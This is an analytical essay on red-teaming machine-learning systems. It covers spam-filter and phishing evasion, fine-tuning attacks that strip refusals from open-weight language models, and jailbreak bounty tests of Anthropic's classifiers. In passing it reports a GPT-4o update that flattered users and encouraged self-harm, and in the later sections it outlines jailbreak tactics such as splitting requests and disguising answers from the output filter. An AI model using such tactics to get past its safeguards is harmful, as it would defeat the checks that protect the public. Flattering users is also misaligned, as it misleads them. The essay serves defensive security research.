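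The company advised customers to turn on the address check, which stops the returned messages. They could also remove the header without affecting the filter. Doing both would be sensible, because with the address check alone, anyone with a mailbox at a customer, including an intruder, can still read the scores.

Raff and colleagues say that no particular remedy is needed, because the researchers did not attack several other parts of the detection system. That shows only that those parts were untested. Cylance made a similar argument about its other components, but none stopped the altered files that Skylight Cyber ran on protected machines. Raff and colleagues also put the Proofpoint case in two conflicting categories: attacks that would not achieve a real attacker's goals and attacks that someone would have clear reasons to carry out. A red team could settle the matter by sending such emails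 through a fully configured product and counting how many reached the inbox.

The verdict is still reasonable, because the fix had little downside and a more robust model might have had a large one. The non-negative spam filter described earlier lost 13.9 points of accuracy on one collection of emails. If 1% of messages are evasion attacks that always fool the ordinary filter and never fool the robust one, the robust filter is worthwhile only if a missed attack is about 14 times as harmful as an ordinary error. If the fixes cut the attack's success rate against the ordinary filter to 10%, a missed attack would have to be about 138 times as harmful.

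Proofpoint's *AI Model Card* (2026) describes how the company now replaces its models. A new model first runs beside the current one on live traffic without affecting deliveries. Staff approve it only if it performs better, and they can return to the old version. Analysts' corrections go into retraining. The company keeps its training methods secret, and the card does not mention adversarial testing. Comparing models this way could lead staff to reject a more robust model because it is slightly less accurate on ordinary mail, unless the test data includes many messages written to evade the filter.

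### The tax-invoice fraud

In the Chinese case, a government tax office used face recognition to confirm the identity of people submitting invoices. Criminals turned photographs of other people into deepfakes, artificial videos that responded as a live person would. The criminals obtained $77 million, according to Raff and colleagues, who cite a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article.

Robust training would have helped little here, because the pictures showed the person whose identity the criminals had stolen. Even a perfect face matcher could have let the criminals in, because the system treated whoever presented a face as its owner.

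Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints or, better, having each user register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing invoices. The key is the stronger remedy because an office can cancel and replace a stolen key, but nobody can replace a face or fingerprint. With a key, an attacker would also need more than a photograph from the internet. Every user would have to visit an office, which is probably acceptable for a system that pays out this much money.

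### Copying a translation model

In the translation case, researchers sent sentences to a commercial service, collected the translations and trained a model that performed about as well. Raff and colleagues thought no defence was needed. The researchers had copied one language pair, but such services offer more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and find real sentences in every language. A thief facing that much work might as well build a translation system from scratch and avoid the legal risk.

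The figure of 5,000 is the number of possible pairs among about 100 languages. A thief could instead copy only the roughly 100 pairs that include English and translate everything else through English. One network can also learn many languages at once, and a large language model translates as one of its many skills, so a thief copying such a model through its answers need not go pair by pair. The estimate therefore greatly overstates what copying would take today.

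The conclusion holds up better than the arithmetic, because the progress that made copying cheaper also produced capable open-weight models. A company that wants a translation product can start from one of those without stealing anything, so it has a reason to copy another model only if that model is clearly better than the free ones.

An attacker who wants to fool the service rather than compete with it needs only a rough copy. To make the service mistranslate a particular message, the copy only has to cover one language pair. A defender should therefore compare the cost of copying with what the attacker hopes to gain from the copy, which may be unrelated to the cost of building the whole product.

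### The steps of a red-team analysis

All three verdicts depend on someone having examined the whole system, because real attackers use whichever part is weakest. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue that this often does not happen. They cite a review of 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming ordinary software. None of the software papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software.

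For a product like Proofpoint's, a fuller analysis would go as follows:

1. List the models, what each one decides, and who can see its inputs, scores and answers. This step alone might have brought the header to light.
2. Write down what attackers want, what it is worth to them and how else they could get it.
3. Agree on the rules of the test, then attack the complete system as customers run it. An attack counts as a success only if it achieves the attacker's goal, such as a phishing email in an inbox.
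4. Fix what the attacks exposed, starting with the routes that are cheapest for an attacker.
5. Test again with people who know about the fixes and try to get around them.

The second step can rule out attacks that look alarming in a laboratory. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed sticker that stops a face-recognition system from identifying someone who wears it on a hat. The sticker is conspicuous, so it does little for a person who wants to pass unnoticed, and a human operator could crop it out of the picture.

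The same step can also turn up attack routes that don't involve a model. From January 2024, attackers sent forged emails through Microsoft's mail service to Proofpoint's own servers, which relayed them. According to DecryptedTech's *Phishing Judo Arrives as Guardio Labs Unveils EchoSpoofing Exploit Used Against ProofPoint*, the attackers sent an average of 3 million emails a day and as many as 14 million at the peak. Proofpoint offered settings that limited this, but they were off by default and many customers did not know about them. A team that tested only the spam model would have missed this larger problem.

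A small code change often removes a flaw in ordinary software completely, but Sinha and colleagues point out that no such patch exists for adversarial examples. They compare these examples to Spectre, a family of processor flaws that manufacturers cannot fully remove. The industry blocks the known attacks, makes new ones harder and adds other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues also note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by surrounding those parts with the right controls, which is the best general argument for Raff and colleagues' position.

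### How fixes outside the model reduce the risk

A fix outside the model weakens the case for robust training if it makes attacks rarer, less damaging or less likely to succeed.

**Limits on queries.** An attacker who cannot query a model cannot refine an attack against it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI how many queries outsiders could make. About 37% said none, 16% said fewer than 100, and 16% said any number. Only 5% said 100 to 1,000, the range that eight of 11 published black-box attacks needed. Many companies could therefore block most of these attacks by limiting queries.

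A limit of 100 queries per account is little use if accounts are free, since an attacker who needs 1,000 queries can open ten accounts. Raff and colleagues therefore want a credit card or security key as well. The barrier should be harder to get past than the model itself. These measures don't suit a spam filter, which has to accept mail from strangers. Its operator has to limit what senders learn from each message, as Proofpoint's address check does.

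Auditing random predictions limits how long attackers can repeat a successful attack, but does not prevent the first one. If auditors examine one prediction in 1,000 and recognise any attack they see, they have a 63% chance of catching an attack used 1,000 times and a 95% chance of catching one used 3,000 times. Audits therefore work well against mass campaigns but poorly against a single large fraud. Raff and colleagues suggest also using information about customers. For example, a translation service user who appears to live in France but queries many language pairs that do not include French may be copying the model.

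**Retraining.** The 2023 paper *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems, Especially Dynamic Ones* argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that keep changing. How much this helps depends on what changes. Adversarial examples built for one version of a bird-guide app worked about equally well on the next, and a spam filter retrained on similar mail may again treat the same words as signs of legitimate mail.

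An attacker who has to fool two different checks with the same input has a harder task. In another of Raff and colleagues' cases, researchers played a specially designed sound while someone talked, which fooled a speaker-recognition system. The system could have accepted calls only from registered phones, so that an impostor would have needed the victim's phone too.

In the grey-box example from the cost model, a second check that stops 90% of the attacks that get past either model would cut the tolerable loss of accuracy from 2.3 points to 0.23. Almost every robust model loses more than that. The second check helps less if it shares a weakness with the first, as when two spam engines trained on the same mail might both trust the word "calculation".

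### What attackers do in practice

The case for starting with these fixes is stronger if attackers rarely use sophisticated methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics. The team, which included researchers from Meta and Norton, drew on three case studies of real systems. The paper's best-known evidence is the set of 100 phishing pages described at the start.

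Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, studied far more pages. They collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, ran them through detectors that look for imitations of well-known brands, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the login form that a detector relied on, and one page spelled Facebook's name in capitals. Other attackers had recoloured the logo or left it out, so the detector could not tell which brand the page was imitating.

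Robust training against small pixel changes would not help when a logo is missing. Ji and colleagues recommend adding another second check, reading the page's text as well as comparing its appearance. They also found that computed changes to logos worked against several detectors, so any absence of such attacks in the wild would be due to attackers' choices rather than the models' strength.

Email attackers have many other easy ways to evade detection. *The Mimic Octopus* describes criminals who damage a document so that scanners cannot read it properly, knowing that Microsoft Word will offer to repair it for the victim. Proofpoint reports that others hide a link's harmful content behind a login page, where a scanner may never reach it.

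Grosse and colleagues' survey helps explain why white-box attacks are rare. Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, said that outsiders could both access their model and submit inputs to it. This fits Raff and colleagues' view that most companies do not face white-box attackers. About a third of respondents were still open to weaker attackers, since 34.6% met the conditions for black-box evasion and 35.3% met those for copying a model through its answers.

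The survey probably understates white-box access. It counts only routes respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. A developer whose model is inside a phone app might well answer that outsiders cannot access it, even though extracting it takes a couple of hours. The percentages are also somewhat lower because they include people who skipped some questions.

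Evasion can be common even when the tactics are simple. Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a student project for Proofpoint, whose classifiers "often face attacks" that change an email's wording but keep it readable. The students built a system for testing different classifiers, attacks and defences against each other. In the cost model, reworded emails count towards p just as much as emails computed with gradients. The evidence on simple tactics therefore supports choosing defences that stop them, but gives little reason to assume that p is small.

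### Attacks that nobody has seen

Defenders can only study the attacks they notice. The 100 phishing pages came from a group that the detector had marked as uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently marked harmless and left out of the group. Gradient attacks are designed to produce that result, so the researchers looked where such attacks were least likely to appear.

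Even within that group, if experts examine 100 evasive pages and find none made with gradients, they can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 3%, assuming they would recognise such a page. They might not, because they cannot tell from an altered logo how its maker chose the change.

Nasr and colleagues reply differently in their study of Gmail. An attacker who never computes a gradient can try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. They expect this to work much like their own attack, which uses the gradient mainly to find the important bytes sooner. If so, a patient attacker can find the same weaknesses without gradients, and testers can use gradients to save time without assuming an unrealistic opponent. Random search works best for attackers who can test in private or query freely, which the fixes above try to prevent.

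*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it adds no new observations. It also says that real attackers lack white-box access to deployed models, although Cylance's customers had such access.

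Most of the detailed evidence about attackers' habits dates from 2023 or earlier, when computing an attack took expertise that few criminals had. AI agents can now do much of that work. Attackers who chose simple tactics because they took less effort may change tactics as the alternatives become easier, so a red team should regularly revisit its list of easier routes. Companies can also include in every audit some inputs that the model confidently classified as harmless, to look for attacks that the phishing study would have missed.

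## Open-weight language models

Hiding scores, limiting queries and adding a second check all require the defender to run the system. A developer who publishes a language model's parameters gives up that control, because anyone can then run the model in private and switch off any filters that came with it. The developer also cannot withdraw the model later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released that August and that now has over 3 million downloads a month.

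Every attacker can hold an open-weight model, so Raff and colleagues' rule would make it an obvious candidate for robust training. The rule is right for attacks on products built with the model, but robust training does little against people who misuse their own copy.

### Attackers who can retrain the model

Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant on a public model. An attacker who wants the assistant to approve a false refund can download the same model, search privately for a message that works, and send only that message to the shop. This is white-box evasion. A model that is harder to fool would protect the shop and other companies too, because many products depend on a few public models and share their weaknesses, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with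 Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models.

Other attackers want the model's help for themselves, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but someone with the parameters can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), a longer version of their paper on adversarial problems, that this attacker is strictly more powerful than one who can only alter inputs. The attacker wants the altered language model for their own use, whereas retraining an image classifier would be pointless because it would only ruin the attacker's own copy.

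In the earlier formula for robust training, the attacker could change inputs within a set 𝒮, but the parameters θ stayed as the defender left them. A defender who also expects retraining has a harder problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\,L(\theta)+\lambda\,\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}H\big(a(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here L is the loss on ordinary text, a is a way of altering the parameters, such as a fine-tuning run, and 𝒜 contains every alteration the attacker has the resources to make. H measures how much dangerous help the altered model gives, and λ sets how much that danger counts relative to ordinary performance. If the attacker had unlimited resources, 𝒜 would include training a dangerous model from scratch, which no choice of θ can prevent. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make that fine-tuning laborious.

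### Measuring harm

H is also difficult to measure. An image model's answer is right or wrong, but only an expert can tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Researchers therefore usually ask another language model to judge the answers, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model. And if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

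Testers must also check that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. This is harder for a language model, which has no fixed list of tasks, than for an image classifier, where measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pictures is enough.

Retraining attacks are also difficult to test because the tester has to search over the model's parameters, which often outnumber the values in an input by a thousand to one, and choose the training data, the length of training and many other settings. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the tester may have chosen badly. The same uncertainty made defences with hidden gradients look strong in image recognition.

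In the short version of their paper, Rando and colleagues mention an opposing view, that language models might be easier to protect than image classifiers because they only have to avoid certain kinds of answer, whatever the prompt, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. This may be true when the developer runs the model, because a separate filter can check the answers. The filter does not protect an open-weight model, since the attacker can remove it.

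### Training defences from 2024

The best-known training defences date from 2024. Three of the four train the model against simulated attacks, and circuit breakers are the exception.

**Adversarial training on prompts.** HarmBench, a standard set of tests for harmful answers, came with a defence modelled on robust training for images. A program searches for prompts that get the model to comply with harmful requests, and training teaches the model to refuse those prompts. The search is slow because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts.

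**Circuit breakers** are a defence that alters a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The defence trains small additions to several layers to keep activations unchanged on harmless text and turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text. The change in direction scrambles the information that later layers would need to produce a useful answer.

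**Latent adversarial training** simulates an attacker who changes the model's activations instead of the words. Activations, like pixels but unlike words, can change by small amounts, so gradients work well for finding attacks. The program finds changes that bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them.

**Tamper-resistant training (TAR).** During training, this defence repeatedly simulates the retraining attack by fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original parameters so that the fine-tuning achieves less. It is the closest of the four to the formula above, but it adds computation because every simulated attack is itself a training run.

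*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared a new defence with circuit breakers, used alone and combined with latent adversarial training. It left out TAR because TAR was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had also found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

### What independent tests found

Casper and colleagues report that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Part of the gap comes from the difference in units, because each step uses a batch of examples, so 300 steps at 16 examples per step is 4,800 examples. Still, several hundred steps is very little work for anyone able to fine-tune a model.

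Some defences fail even without a deliberate attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed the effects of leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

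A likely explanation is that training late in a model's development mostly hides abilities instead of removing them. The knowledge is still in the parameters, and a little more training makes it accessible again.

Work from 2026 has not changed this situation much. Researchers had used such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare their results, so *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) gives its finding in its title. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting a small, safety-critical part of the parameters, for example by freezing or encrypting it, while users train the rest. Its threat model excludes attackers who replace or retrain the protected part, on the ground that this costs far more than ordinary fine-tuning, but a serious attacker might well spend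 that much. Encryption also has the same weakness as on phones, because the attacker's computer has to decrypt the parameters to use them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They removed text on certain biological topics from the training data in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list and keeps the document if it contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
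2. A small language model reads the others and removes those it rates as too closely related to biological threats.

The second stage used 0.83% of the computation needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped it and discarded everything the first stage had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. By comparison, robust training for images took about nine times the normal computation per step.

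They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

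The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that filtering may still affect beneficial abilities. A medical researcher might notice gaps that general tests miss.

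Even the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues think the training data is the real obstacle. The biology texts they used for the attack came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous texts might be harder to obtain. That obstacle would stop most amateurs, but a well-funded group could pay for the data. Tse and colleagues point out that such a group could then publish the retrained model, so nobody else would have to repeat the work.

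The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers gave them a paper's abstract containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker with a good search tool could read the results without a model, although a capable model might interpret them better than the attacker could.

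Data filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Detailed scientific facts come from relatively few documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning the facts. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models less toxic, probably because rudeness requires no special knowledge. In cybersecurity, the skills for attacking and defending a system overlap so much that removing one set could damage the other.

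It is also unclear whether filtering works as well in larger models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on far less data than commercial developers use. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without the halving. Halving may have removed too little, since a model can still learn a fact from the remaining documents.

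### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

Nobody had a reliable way to prevent retraining, so OpenAI tried to find out how much harm retraining could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

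They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology by teaching it to use a web browser and solve problems from specialist datasets. They trained another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared both versions with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's service, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

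| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Worse | About equal to all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
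| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | About 3 points worse | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The hacking version barely improved, since the original model had never refused those tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor use of time. No model, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

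OpenAI had classified o3 as below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It concluded that even the worst version of gpt-oss was below that level, and that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. It released the model in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. OpenAI was therefore right to judge the model by what it could do with its refusals removed.

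### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. In response, it added training data on laboratory errors and a new test based on procedures not available online.

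OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model, in every test, make several attempts at each step and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this in the hacking tests, where it raised scores by at most four points, and expected little benefit from repeating it elsewhere.

The reviewers also wanted to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from the criteria for "High" capability, because it covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. The model's weakness at this kind of task was one reason OpenAI gave for placing it below "High", so keeping the test made release easier to justify. But the model also fell short of the experts on the new test with unpublished procedures, so its placement below "High" did not depend on the disputed test alone.

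The reviewers' third proposal was to measure what an attacker could gain by using gpt-oss only for questions that hosted models refuse. OpenAI replied that hosted models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair answer about those tests, but it leaves the reviewers' question open because an attacker would ask the dangerous questions, for which a model that doesn't refuse would be most useful.

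### When the argument for release fails

OpenAI argues that a release is acceptable if even the worst version of the model adds little danger. This argument requires the test to come close to producing that version. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that putting the filtered documents back into training might have made the model more dangerous. They also had limited time, while attackers can keep trying for years and use tools developed after the release.

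The comparison with other models must also be fair. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three Chinese models, so they underestimated the danger that attackers could already create with those models. The same training would probably have raised the other models' scores, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little danger.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the one with open-weight models. OpenAI can monitor people who use o3, close their accounts and withdraw the model. It would lose these options if it published the weights of an equally capable model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter limit on dangerous capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

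More seriously, each release changes the standard for the next. If every new model may score 4 points higher than the best existing one, ten releases can raise the score by 40 points without any developer breaking the rule. The standard changed even while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was available. Wallace and colleagues warn about this effect and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. A fixed limit would account for that, provided developers did not raise it whenever a competitor exceeded it.

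The argument fails when a model is dangerous in absolute terms. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind. If that holds, open-weight models with similar skills would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The first developer to publish one could not claim that it added little risk, but the second could, even if its model were just as dangerous.

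Tests that leave refusals in place will also become more misleading as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models than in smaller ones.

### Releases in 2026

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the ten most downloaded families of language models released in 2025, limited to one family per developer. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under harmful fine-tuning, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training. Six described some filtering of training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. Developers may have done more than they published.

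Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test in 2026. It released two open-weight models, Inkling on 15 July and Inkling-Small on 30 July (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026; *Inkling-Small Model Card*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own safety tests, red-teaming by four outside organisations, and versions of both models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models.

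Thinking Machines appears to have used the milder half of OpenAI's method, since it describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking. Removing refusals accounted for much of OpenAI's improvement in biology, so the shorter test probably reveals a good part of the danger. It could miss more in a model with less general training than gpt-oss, because specialist training might help such a model more. Thinking Machines also considered whether its models would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, which test scores alone do not measure.

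The company reports no tamper-resistant training. It says that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights, and treats filtering dangerous knowledge as a promising but unsettled research question.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners tested it first, then more people gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. They recommend worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release, but they do not say whether GLM-5.3's evaluations included one.

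Staged release gives defenders time to fix their systems and lets the developer change its mind before releasing the parameters. Thinking Machines suggests an additional stage in which users fine-tune a model on the developer's computers without receiving the parameters. The developer can then see how people try to misuse the model and stop them. If the results are bad enough, it can keep the model on its own servers permanently.

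## Language models served from the developer's own computers

A developer that keeps a language model on its own servers can add filters that users cannot remove, and can change the filters when someone gets past them. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models without releasing their parameters, has tested such filters at length and published the results. These results apply only to attackers with black-box access, so the company also has to stop anyone from stealing the parameters, which developers usually call weights.

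### Training the filters

A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. A jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use to a novice trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need many detailed answers and could not tell which were wrong.

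The defence adds two more language models. The input filter scores the user's prompt. The output filter scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Anthropic trains the filters as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining school chemistry is permitted.
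2. Have a language model without safety training write prompts on everything in the list, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Give a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it write new attacks.
5. Add ordinary harmless prompts and train the filters to tell the two kinds apart.

Anthropic's filters for Claude combine robust training with red-teaming. Anthropic trains the filters on adversarial examples, many of which imitate attacks that red teams and outsiders have found, and leaves Claude itself unchanged. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can generate many variations on it and retrain the filters. Mądry and colleagues' method for images searches for the inputs on which the current model fails worst. Anthropic's training is looser because it generates attacks from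 descriptions of known techniques instead.

### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Under a stricter standard that required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

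If building a weapon took ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that even imperfect filters could greatly reduce the danger. This kind of calculation overstates the protection, because an attacker can retry a failed question or look for the missing step elsewhere.

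The red team also found a flaw outside the filters that a test of the filters alone would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in practice. Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the new filters. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%.

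The system that did well against human attackers is therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. To compare them in the cost model, suppose that one prompt in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that either version lowers the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Leaving computing costs aside, the prototype is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 540,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. For the version with fewer wrong refusals, the ratio is about 4,700. Help with a weapon of mass destruction could meet either threshold, but few customers would keep using a service that refused nearly half of their prompts.

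In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. In all, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

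Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. This put the participants in a similar position to the programs that practised against a frozen copy of KataGo.

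### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing of the earlier design uncovered four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attackers broke a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that the output filter could not interpret it without seeing the prompt.

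Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. One of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. The gap between the two suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability than either did.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that examines the prompt and answer together. In front of it, they put a filter that needs less compute and passes suspicious exchanges on for a second check instead of refusing them. For this first filter they used a linear probe, a linear classifier applied to activations that Claude already computes while writing its answer, so running it takes almost no extra compute.

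In the table, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
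| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% figure compares this rate with the 0.38 points measured in 2025. The earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer comparison, so most of the drop did not come from the new design. Even so, 0.05% is far smaller than the 7.6 points of accuracy that robust training loses on average for CIFAR-10. In the example above, a 0.05% refusal rate would lower the required harm ratio to about 600 if the protection were equally good.

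Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This result is a reason to interpret all these tests cautiously.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance q of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n failures, a tester can be 95% confident that q is below the value that would make such a run only 5% likely:

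$$(1-q)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 3,000 failures, the success rate is probably below 0.1%. The earlier limits for audits and phishing pages come from the same rule.

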